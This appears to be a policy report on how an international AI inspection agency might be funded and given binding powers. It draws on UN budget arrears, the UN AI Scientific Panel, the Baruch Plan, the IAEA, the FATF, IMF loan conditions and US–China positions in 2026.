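An AI agency could face the same tactics. A government that disliked an inspection could delay its whole contribution until the agency dropped the matter, or calculate what the inspections cost and withhold its share of that amount. Both would break the rules, but the UN has had little success preventing either.

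### Most members pay late

The United States causes most of the shortfall, owing 73% of all unpaid regular budget dues on 30 April. But most members pay late. According to the United Nations (2026), only 55 of the 193 members paid their 2026 dues in full by 8 February, the end of the 30 days allowed. By 1 October, 143 had paid in full and 50 still owed money.

China, the second-largest contributor, had not paid in full by 18 August. It normally pays everything it owes, but months late. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) attributes the delays largely to a desire to control UN affairs. This motive is hard to prove, but late payment from China creates a serious problem because its share is a fifth of the budget.

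The United States has long paid the UN about a year late, a practice that began when President Reagan withheld money, according to an older Congressional Research Service briefing. Even a friendly US administration may therefore leave the UN short of cash for much of the year.

Suppose the $300 million AI agency described in the section on budgets used the UN scale. If every other member paid in January but the United States and China had paid nothing by the end of August, the agency would have received $174 million, while eight months of normal work would have cost $200 million. It would need to cover the gap from reserves or send inspectors home, even if both countries intended to pay in the autumn.

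### Why budget cuts do not solve the cash crisis

The UN has to pay salaries every month but cannot predict when dues will arrive. By the end of September 2025 it had borrowed everything in its main cash reserve, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*. It expected to start drawing on a second reserve in October, which would leave only surplus cash from closed tribunals.

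Cutting the UN's budget also cuts what members owe, so if they pay the same proportion of their smaller bills, the proportional gap stays the same. For 2026 the UN's controller was counting on about 90% of dues, which would leave the UN about $345 million short of its approved budget. Ronny Patz, an expert on UN finance, told Reuters in August that without a large US payment the UN might struggle to pay salaries in the last two or three months of the year. With such a payment, he thought the UN would get through the year with no reserves.

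A financial rule made the problem worse. The UN had to return any money left in its budget at the end of a period by deducting it from members' later bills, even when it had underspent because dues had not arrived.

For example, suppose an agency has a budget of $100 million but collects only $80 million. It leaves posts empty and spends the $80 million, so its accounts show $20 million of the budget unspent. It must deduct that $20 million from members' bills for the next year, which then total $80 million, although it still has $100 million of work to do. If members again pay 80% of what they owe, the agency receives $64 million.

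In October 2025 Guterres warned that the UN might have to return $600 million in this way in 2027, and called it a "race to bankruptcy", the United Nations reported. He asked the General Assembly to suspend the deductions temporarily. Suspending them would let the UN bill for its full budget but would not make anyone pay. Governments that have paid in full would also lose a reduction in their next bill. The EU's representative insisted that emergency measures should not place extra burdens on reliable payers.

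An AI agency could avoid the worst of this by keeping its unspent money and building a reserve large enough to cover several months of expenses. Its founders would have to write both into its financial rules at the start, since members may be reluctant to give up refunds later.

### Losing a vote is a weak penalty

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. This rule may have influenced the US decision to pay $725 million. In August Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more. After the money arrived, Haq said the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027. But the penalty may not have been the reason for the payment, since Trump was also due to address the Assembly the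 following week and his administration did not immediately explain the decision.

Even if the threat worked, the resulting payment was enough to protect the vote but far too small to clear the debt. At current rates, the United States owes about $2.1 billion a year for the regular budget and peacekeeping combined, so Article 19 would let it stay roughly $4 billion behind indefinitely and keep its vote.

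The penalty also takes effect slowly. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found that under a proposed 83% cut to the main US account for international dues, the United States would risk losing its Assembly vote only after three years. An AI laboratory could train several generations of models in that time. A country that lost its vote might also get a grace period, and a permanent member would keep its veto in the Security Council.

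Members that have already passed the limit face little further penalty. Venezuela owed $38 million in 2025, more than 16 times its dues for that year, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation. Its economic troubles probably explain much of this debt, but the penalty evidently did not get Venezuela to pay. Guterres has asked governments to revise the system.

### The UN's AI bodies rely on donors and borrowed staff

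The UN General Assembly told the Secretariat to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue from existing resources, so they got no new money from the regular budget. Within weeks, Guterres proposed abolishing almost a fifth of the Secretariat's posts.

At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, a journalist told Guterres that the UN system had no money and asked how it would support the Panel. He replied that there would be many ways to find funding because the Panel served a global interest, and that he expected member states to pay their dues. Asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said only that "obligations are obligations".

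In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without their money and help. The United States and China are not on the list. Their absence limits their financial influence over the Panel, but it also means that neither has helped pay for evidence that a future agreement might need.

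The report lists donors' names but not the size of any contribution. This only partly meets the aim of the Assembly, which had encouraged donors to make their contributions public "in the interest of full transparency". No overall cost for the Panel or the Dialogue appears to be public either, so the UN's own share cannot be calculated.

The Panel's staff list names 21 people, many of whom probably have other duties. Nine are from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, including its head, Amandeep Gill, and two who work on fundraising and logistics. Another nine, the rapporteurs, come from other parts of the UN, such as the ITU and UNESCO. The remaining three are editors from United Nations University, who answer to the Panel on content.

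Borrowing staff is a cheap way to start, but the ITU or UNESCO loses some of their time and could recall them when its own money runs short.

Governments asked for a UN digital office in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Three months later, the General Assembly created it by converting the posts of the UN's technology envoy but refused ten additional posts, including a director and two policy researchers, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

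The Assembly's budget advisers wanted to check for overlap with other UN bodies first and review the office's needs later, which is a normal precaution. The UN then requested more resources for the office in its first budget proposal for 2026, shortly before Guterres had to reduce the overall budget.

### Conflicts of interest on the Scientific Panel

Dependence on donors has raised doubts about the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel's first report does not disclose the conditions attached to donations or the interests of individual members. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

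Several members work for companies with a stake in the Panel's findings. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. Another member founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. The page lists no one as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 25 September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. According to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be biased, but it does not prove that a donor or employer changed a finding. The Panel's report contains conclusions that AI companies might dislike, including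 that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

Excluding everyone with industry ties would also deprive the Panel of people who know how companies build these systems. A better remedy is to publish members' interests and keep members away from findings that affect their employers. The Assembly requires members to disclose their conflicts but does not require the UN to publish them. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of disclosures, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular output.

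### Whose income is most secure

Voluntary contributions make up nearly three quarters of the UN's funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and donors increasingly earmark them. The UN can therefore lose money when members do not pay their dues or when donors change their minds.

The OECD is exposed in similar ways on a smaller scale. The US share of its main budget is about €42 million a year, equal to 12% of the combined budget. The OECD could probably survive losing that money by making cuts, but it would have more difficulty if several members also stopped their voluntary contributions.

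The IMF and the World Bank's main lending arm have the most secure income. They fund themselves mainly from their own earnings, so a member cannot cause a cash crisis at either by withholding annual dues. IDA is less secure because it depends more on donors. Financial security does not make the IMF or the main lending arm politically independent, because their largest shareholders still have the most votes on how they spend the money.

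An AI agency could copy part of this model if its founders paid for an endowment at the start. At a 4% annual return, a $7.5 billion endowment would produce $300 million a year. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a sum 25 times the agency's yearly budget, but a member that later objected to an inspection could not take its money back.

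## Historical cases: how other international bodies gained or failed to gain binding powers

An endowment could protect an AI agency's income, but inspectors would still need the right to enter data centres and a way to make governments act on their findings. States faced a similar problem with nuclear technology in 1946, when they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. The IAEA did gain power over some states by inspecting them, as did the FATF by listing them publicly and the IMF by withholding loans.

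### The Baruch Plan put American disarmament last

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep nuclear energy peaceful. The US representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan on 14 June. He based it on a report that advisers to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had completed in March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the advisers assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector could never be sure what a government would do with the plant next.

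Baruch therefore proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and licensed and inspected the rest. It alone would have been allowed to research atomic explosives. It would also have surveyed the world's uranium and thorium, and spread its plants and stockpiles across many countries. Oppenheimer's group had wanted the plants spread out so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

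International ownership would also have made inspection simpler. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would be what Baruch called an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not need to work out the owner's intentions.

Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the Authority's work. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working. Baruch gave no budget for the Authority and did not say how members would share its costs, although it would have had to run plants and laboratories around the world.

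The Soviet Union had good reason to dislike the order of these steps. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States would have given up very little. The Americans could then have abandoned the process and kept both their bombs and the information about Soviet uranium.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the Security Council veto. This was just as unattractive to the United States, which would have disarmed before anyone could reliably check on the others.

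The Soviet government was willing to accept some inspection. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but these would have worked within the Security Council, where he had a veto. Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons.

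Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that removing it would have achieved much. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious sanction would have been the threat of war, and other states could make that threat without a vote.

The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

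By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, so a fairer sequence of inspection and disarmament might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Sequence still matters for AI, because if the United States asked China to declare its data centres while American laboratories carried on training, China would have the same objection as Stalin. An agreement would have a better chance if both countries declared their chips and paused their largest training runs on the same day.

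### The IAEA gained most of its powers from later treaties

Governments created the IAEA in 1957 with a much smaller role. It would help countries use nuclear energy and check that nobody had diverted nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, covered only projects that the agency supported or that governments asked it to inspect. A country that built reactors without help could therefore avoid inspection by not requesting it.

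Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. China and France joined only in 1992. The treaty gave the IAEA the task of applying the safeguards, and each country then signed a safeguards agreement with it, so the IAEA did not need to amend its statute.

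The treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that this was because the superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other's weapons and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting them. The treaty also required far less of the superpowers than Baruch's proposal would have.

Non-nuclear countries had their own reasons to accept inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage. But inspections would also let West Germany show that it was not secretly building a bomb, which made a Soviet attack less likely. Nuclear plants are fairly separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors would learn little else of military value.

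Under a standard NPT agreement, a government declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors measure and sample material, compare what they find with the records, attach seals and install cameras. Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared facilities. The agency can request a special inspection elsewhere, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text its Board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take environmental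 samples that may reveal undeclared work.

According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force by the end of 2024, 27 years after the Board approved the text. The agency could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this for declared material but could not rule out secret activities. The total was still 75 in the next annual report, according to a statement by the European Union (2026).

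The IAEA, the most successful international inspectorate, mainly inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have voluntary agreements under which it checks selected facilities. The United States and China have therefore never accepted the kind of inspection that an AI control regime would need from them.

Small exemptions can also become gaps in oversight. In the 1970s the IAEA began excusing countries with little or no nuclear material from many of its checks. Its Board decided in 2005 that the original version of this exemption was a weakness. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had it, and the agency could not draw any conclusion about them. An AI treaty might reasonably exempt countries with few chips, but the exemption should end automatically when a large shipment arrives, without renegotiation.

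### Nuclear inspections are fairly cheap

Safeguards account for €172.4 million of the IAEA's regular budget for 2026, or about two fifths, at the exchange rate of one dollar to the euro that the IAEA used to calculate members' dues. This amount falls within Curl's range for enforcing AI standards.

In 2024, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Dividing the 2026 safeguards budget by those counts gives roughly €130,000 per site or €57,000 per field activity, including work at headquarters and in laboratories. Keeping two inspectors at an AI data centre around the clock would cost about $5 million a year, using the staffing and pay assumed in the section on budgets. The IAEA can spend much less per site because it visits most sites only occasionally and leaves seals and cameras in place between visits. An AI agency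 would need equally trustworthy chip meters or records before it could rely on occasional visits.

The IAEA also has trouble collecting its dues. Unpaid contributions reached €124.2 million, almost a third of its 2025 assessment, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The EU warned of a serious risk that the agency would run short of cash.

### North Korea and Iran showed the limits of inspection

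North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors' samples then suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency reported this to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

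The United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's nuclear program in 1994, and inspectors monitored it until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. The IAEA had warned about the program 13 years earlier, so the main failure was in the response. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency still aims to be ready to return "if and when requested".

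The Security Council acted sooner against Iran, which had concealed nuclear work for years, and imposed sanctions from 2006, when Iran had no bomb. In 2015 Iran accepted stricter limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. A resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) ended the earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA had submitted an agreed report. This gave the inspectors' findings direct legal effect.

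The 2015 resolution also reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that vote. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure in August 2025. The IAEA's Board noted that six earlier resolutions applied again from 28 September, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), although Russia and China rejected this.

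An AI agreement could use the same idea to make penalties automatic unless the Security Council stopped them. All five permanent members would first have to allow this. They accepted it in 2015 for penalties against Iran, but the United States and China would be much more reluctant to accept it for penalties against themselves.

The return of sanctions did not restore inspections. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Access had worsened since a year earlier, when inspectors had been back at many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

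Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, but since the June 2025 attacks it has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of near weapons-grade uranium, which is potentially enough for ten bombs.

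Iran also complained about the confidentiality of inspections after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The complaint may be partly an excuse, but confidentiality is a real problem for AI inspections too, because reports on the location and layout of a data centre would help someone who wanted to attack it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt a violator's AI projects if necessary. This could deter cheating, but it could also give a nervous government a reason to hide its chips.

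### The FATF relies on banks to punish weak rules

The G7 created the FATF in 1989, and its small secretariat is at the OECD in Paris. It has no treaty and no inspectors with a legal right of entry. Members fund it through contributions on a scale based on the OECD's. They also lend officials to carry out reviews, which keeps the FATF's own costs low. It has about 40 members, including China and the United States, and regional partner bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories.

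The FATF publishes 40 recommendations on fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Officials from other countries review each member's laws and visit the country to see how well those laws work. They might check whether police can find out who really owns a company. All the members then discuss and adopt the officials' report. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets time to improve before the FATF considers listing it.

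Countries on the FATF's "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and in October 2025 it contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks members to apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries, and in some cases to take stronger countermeasures. Banks often become more cautious about grey-listed countries too, since dealing with them involves more paperwork and risk.

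This pressure can change laws. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Security Council Resolution 1373 had already required every state to adopt such laws, so the lists helped to enforce a rule that the Council had struggled to enforce alone.

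Researchers disagree about how much money grey-listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, based on a machine-learning analysis of 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records from the SWIFT bank messaging network in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments. The number of payments these countries sent did not change, and there was little evidence of an effect on trade. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent fall in cross-border bank flows in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017).

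These results are partly compatible because the researchers measured different things. A bank might stop handling many small payments while a few large investments continue, or investors might leave while ordinary trade goes on. The effect of a listing is also hard to separate from the effect of the problems that led to it, since investors may already have been leaving a badly run country. The evidence that lists change laws is stronger than the evidence that they cause any particular financial loss.

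Better laws do not necessarily reduce crime either. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal money. His estimate depends on rough global figures and does not measure how much crime the rules deter. But an AI rating system could have a similar weakness if governments passed good laws that barely changed what laboratories did.

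The FATF has sometimes put pressure on a major power. Its first list of uncooperative countries, published in June 2000, included Russia. Russia, which was then economically weak and wanted closer ties with the West, passed new laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest possible rating for rules on company ownership but did not list it. Even if it had, banks could hardly have avoided the country that issues the dollar.

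A similar list for AI would probably work best on countries that want data centres but do not control the technology. The United Arab Emirates, which is trying to become a centre for AI computing, was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024 and made extensive changes to get off it. It might respond similarly if a poor AI rating threatened its supply of American chips.

### IMF borrowers carry out only some of their promises

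The IMF has a stronger means of enforcing its loan conditions, because it can withhold the next instalment. Some conditions are numerical, such as a limit on the budget deficit, while structural conditions require changes to laws or institutions. A government that misses a condition can ask for a waiver. If it falls too far behind, the programme may stop.

In its 2007 report *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined 216 programmes approved between 1995 and 2004. Borrowers met only 54% of structural conditions on time, and many of the conditions would have brought little lasting change even if borrowers had met them.

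In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues studied programmes approved between 1992 and 2002, more than two fifths of which broke down permanently. Programmes were more likely to fail where special interests were strong in parliament, the government was unstable or divided, or the civil service was inefficient. Once the researchers had accounted for these political factors, the number and type of conditions made little difference. Adding more conditions is therefore unlikely to rescue a programme that powerful groups at home oppose.

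Correlational evidence suggests that the IMF also gives easier terms to governments with something to offer its largest shareholders. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), Randall Stone found that the Fund enforced conditions less rigorously on African countries with close ties to influential countries, such as those receiving more US aid. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland's *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries and found that countries serving on the UN Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions.

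The IMF has even less leverage over the leading AI states because they do not borrow from it. That could change. The United Kingdom, a permanent member of the Security Council and a member of the new G7, took an IMF loan in 1976 and had to cut public spending. But an AI regime cannot depend on the United States or China having a currency crisis, and even then the IMF's Articles would require the loan conditions to serve economic aims.

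The IMF might be able to use loan conditions with a borrower that hosted a large foreign data centre. But even if the Fund found a legal basis for asking about training runs there, the company running them could move later projects to a country that did not need a loan.

### Each body had power over states that needed something

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Source of authority | Money | Means of enforcement | Result |
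|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Proposed treaty | Not specified | Swift punishment with no veto | Never took effect |
| IAEA | Statute, NPT and agreements with each state | Mainly assessed contributions for inspections | Inspection and reports to the Security Council | Regular checks in most countries, but North Korea built a bomb |
| FATF | Political agreement, supported by national laws | Members' contributions and borrowed officials | Public lists, followed by pressure from banks and governments | Many countries changed their laws; the effect on crime is unclear |
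| IMF conditionality | IMF Articles and loan arrangements | Income from lending | Withholding loan instalments | Borrowers met about half of structural conditions on time |

The three existing bodies all control or influence access to something valuable. A country that refuses nuclear safeguards may be unable to buy reactors and fuel, a country on the FATF's black list may lose banking services, and a government that ignores the IMF may lose its loan. North Korea, which was already isolated and had less to lose, left the nuclear safeguards system and was still on the FATF's black list in October 2025.

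Powerful countries also made sure that these systems placed relatively few burdens on them. The NPT let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, the FATF has never blacklisted a G7 member, and the IMF's largest shareholders seldom need its loans. An AI control regime would be harder to establish because it would restrict laboratories in the same countries that are needed to create it.

The IAEA and the FATF also added powers gradually. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the FATF took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 2001. An existing institution could respond to a crisis more quickly than one that governments still had to create. However, the first AI crisis could be too severe for institutions to learn from it.

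### AI is harder to inspect, but its chips offer some leverage

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Companies lead AI's development, it already has uses throughout the economy, and many of its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds less security once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so it may be harder to persuade the leading powers that they have enough.

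Private developers are the easier part of this problem. Most banks are also private, and FATF standards apply to them through national law. Governments could likewise require AI companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Microsoft commissioned case studies of the IAEA, the FATF and other bodies for *Global Governance* (2024), which favours industry standards supported by domestic regulation and international agreements. Microsoft has an interest in helping to write those standards. The FATF is a useful contrast because governments, rather than banks, decide which countries it lists.

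Military secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A nuclear inspector can examine an enrichment plant without learning much about a country's tanks or its telephone companies. But one AI data centre may serve an army, a hospital and several banks. Inspectors who looked closely enough to identify a forbidden training run might see secrets belonging to all these users, while a less thorough inspection might miss the run.

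The ownership rule in the Baruch Plan suggests a way to reduce this conflict. Suppose a treaty allowed large clusters of advanced chips only in registered facilities. An unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, so inspectors could identify it by counting chips, without reading any code. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses much the same logic. Inspectors would still need to examine computing work inside the registered facilities, but they would have far fewer places to search for secret facilities.

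*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also covers a study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become manageable if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods and institutions early. He thinks the remaining difficulties could be similar to those nuclear agreements have successfully handled. Verification is easier because inspectors could trace chips from a small number of factories to their buyers.

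Chips are easier to hide than nuclear material in one important way, since they give off no radiation and leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find on a wall. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it and run it elsewhere, perhaps on fewer chips. Hardware controls are therefore better at limiting new training than at recovering a dangerous model after its release.

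The IAEA took about six years to turn the discovery in Iraq into a model agreement, and many countries took much longer to accept it. Similar delays would make an AI inspectorate's work harder. It would have to start tracking new chips as soon as possible, because every year without records would leave more chips that inspectors could not trace.

The chip supply could play the role that banks play for the FATF. Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could block sales to anyone outside the regime. China still has reasons to want access to the most advanced chips, though this leverage will weaken as its own industry improves. American laboratories depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is likely to cut off the United States, whose military protection both value. Withholding chips would therefore work much better against China than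 against the United States, and China could fairly object, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that the rules would preserve an American lead.

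## Votes, withdrawals and statements: what governments will accept

Governments have not yet voted on international inspections or limits for frontier AI, but their votes on weaker proposals, their decisions to join or leave organisations, and the declarations they have signed give some idea of how much authority they would grant. Most support scientific advice and discussion. Only about 20 have publicly asked UN members to explore a body that could help with verification, and neither the United States nor China is among them.

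### From consensus to a recorded vote

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although at the same meeting it demanded a recorded vote on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

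On 12 February 2026 the United States did demand a vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

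The US delegate cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also complained that members were not selected transparently, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates.

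Only the complaint about selection was new. The Panel's mandate was the same as in August, so the other objections would have applied then too. The vote therefore suggests that the US government had become more willing to publicly oppose a UN role.

### Why 117 votes say little about enforcement

A vote for the Panel created no duty to report, pay more or admit inspectors, so a government that hoped for training and computing power could vote yes and still refuse inspections of its data centres. Governments supported the Panel for different reasons. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", the EU stressed scientific independence, and the United Kingdom wanted the experts to publish their working procedures.

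Ukraine objected to a Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank, but it had joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, so its abstention had little to do with the Panel's powers. Another 72 members recorded no vote. Some delegations may have been absent, and others may have lost their vote over unpaid dues.

The earlier consensus is no better as evidence, because the agreed text was vague. An agreement on inspections would have to settle the details that text left out.

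Governments also tend to give less support to agreements that demand more of them. They have been slow to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, for example. A government's willingness to change its laws, pay for inspectors or give up sales would be much better evidence that it supports an AI control regime than its vote for a panel.

### The United States rejects global rules but talks to China

After the February vote, US diplomat Lauren Lovelace said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

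The Trump administration has also been pulling the US out of international organisations. The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, and in July 2025 the administration announced that the US would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. These 66 included the IPCC, the main model for the UN's AI panel.

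Most of these decisions had little to do with AI, but they make any American promise to a new agency less reliable. The United States has not left international institutions entirely. It kept its seat and veto on the Security Council, and the January list did not include the ITU, the IMF or the World Bank. On the day the United States opposed the AI panel, the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to a unit that inspects the UN's management.

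At home, the administration has relied mainly on self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI's president, xAI founder Elon Musk, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

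Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. A company that received a bad audit would not have to stop training a model. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, the United States would have some of the domestic systems that an international agreement would need, since governments could compare audits before allowing in foreign inspectors.

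In late September, the administration agreed with China to hold a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

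Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that day, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear what these guardrails would require. The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before they met.

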